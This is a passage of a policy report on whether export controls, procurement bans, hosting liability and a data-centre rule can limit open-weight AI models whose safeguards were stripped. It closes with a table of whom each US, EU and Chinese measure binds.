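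Proposals for stricter rules focus on where a model comes from rather than whether someone has removed its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reported in November that the administration was considering requiring US companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Both measures would bind operators that follow the law. Lawfare also describes discussion of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which could reduce the number of American hosts but wouldn't affect copies people already have.

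An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models. Chinese models already accounted for about 61% of the tokens processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

### What export controls can reach

Export controls work best while a company still controls the model or the computers that run it. The US rule of January 2025 on exporting weights covered only closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule excluded "published" weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one. The government formally rescinded the rule, including its control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

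Hosted models are much easier to control than open ones, as a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 shows. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled both models for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says that treating model access as an export is legally novel. The order could take effect because customers used the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. The same order to the publisher of an open model wouldn't disable copies that people had already downloaded.

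A newer rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, applies to chip exporters and data-centre operators. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running Kimi K3 on 64 H100s would use about a twelfth of that. The rule may slow the training of future models, but it isn't designed to stop someone from running a model with its safeguards removed.

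The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. That bill concerns access to computing power, not the release of weights.

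China could restrict its own publishers. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to its export control list. While the proposal is pending, exporters have to register any exports of these technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it isn't yet clear what counts as exporting an AI model. The interim registration system didn't stop Moonshot from posting Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

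Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips and data centres are plausible targets because someone has to own and run them. Controlling the weights themselves would require publishers to check who downloads them. According to an article in Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access and do little about misuse within the exporting country.

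The table shows whom each rule or proposal binds.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Effect on a private operator with a stripped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Publishers, and modifiers above the compute threshold | Little or none |
| White House review before release | Voluntary, with open models exempt | No one legally | None |
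| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies, by their own commitment | None |
| Disclosing the use of Chinese models | Under consideration | US companies that use them | None |
| Barring Chinese open models from government work | Proposed | Agencies and contractors | None |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Under discussion | Hosts | Could make copies harder to find or run |
| US data-centre rule | In force | Chip exporters and data-centre operators | None, unless the operator is a covered company renting computing power on a large scale |
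| China's expanded export list | Draft, with interim registration in force | Chinese exporters, possibly including publishers | None |
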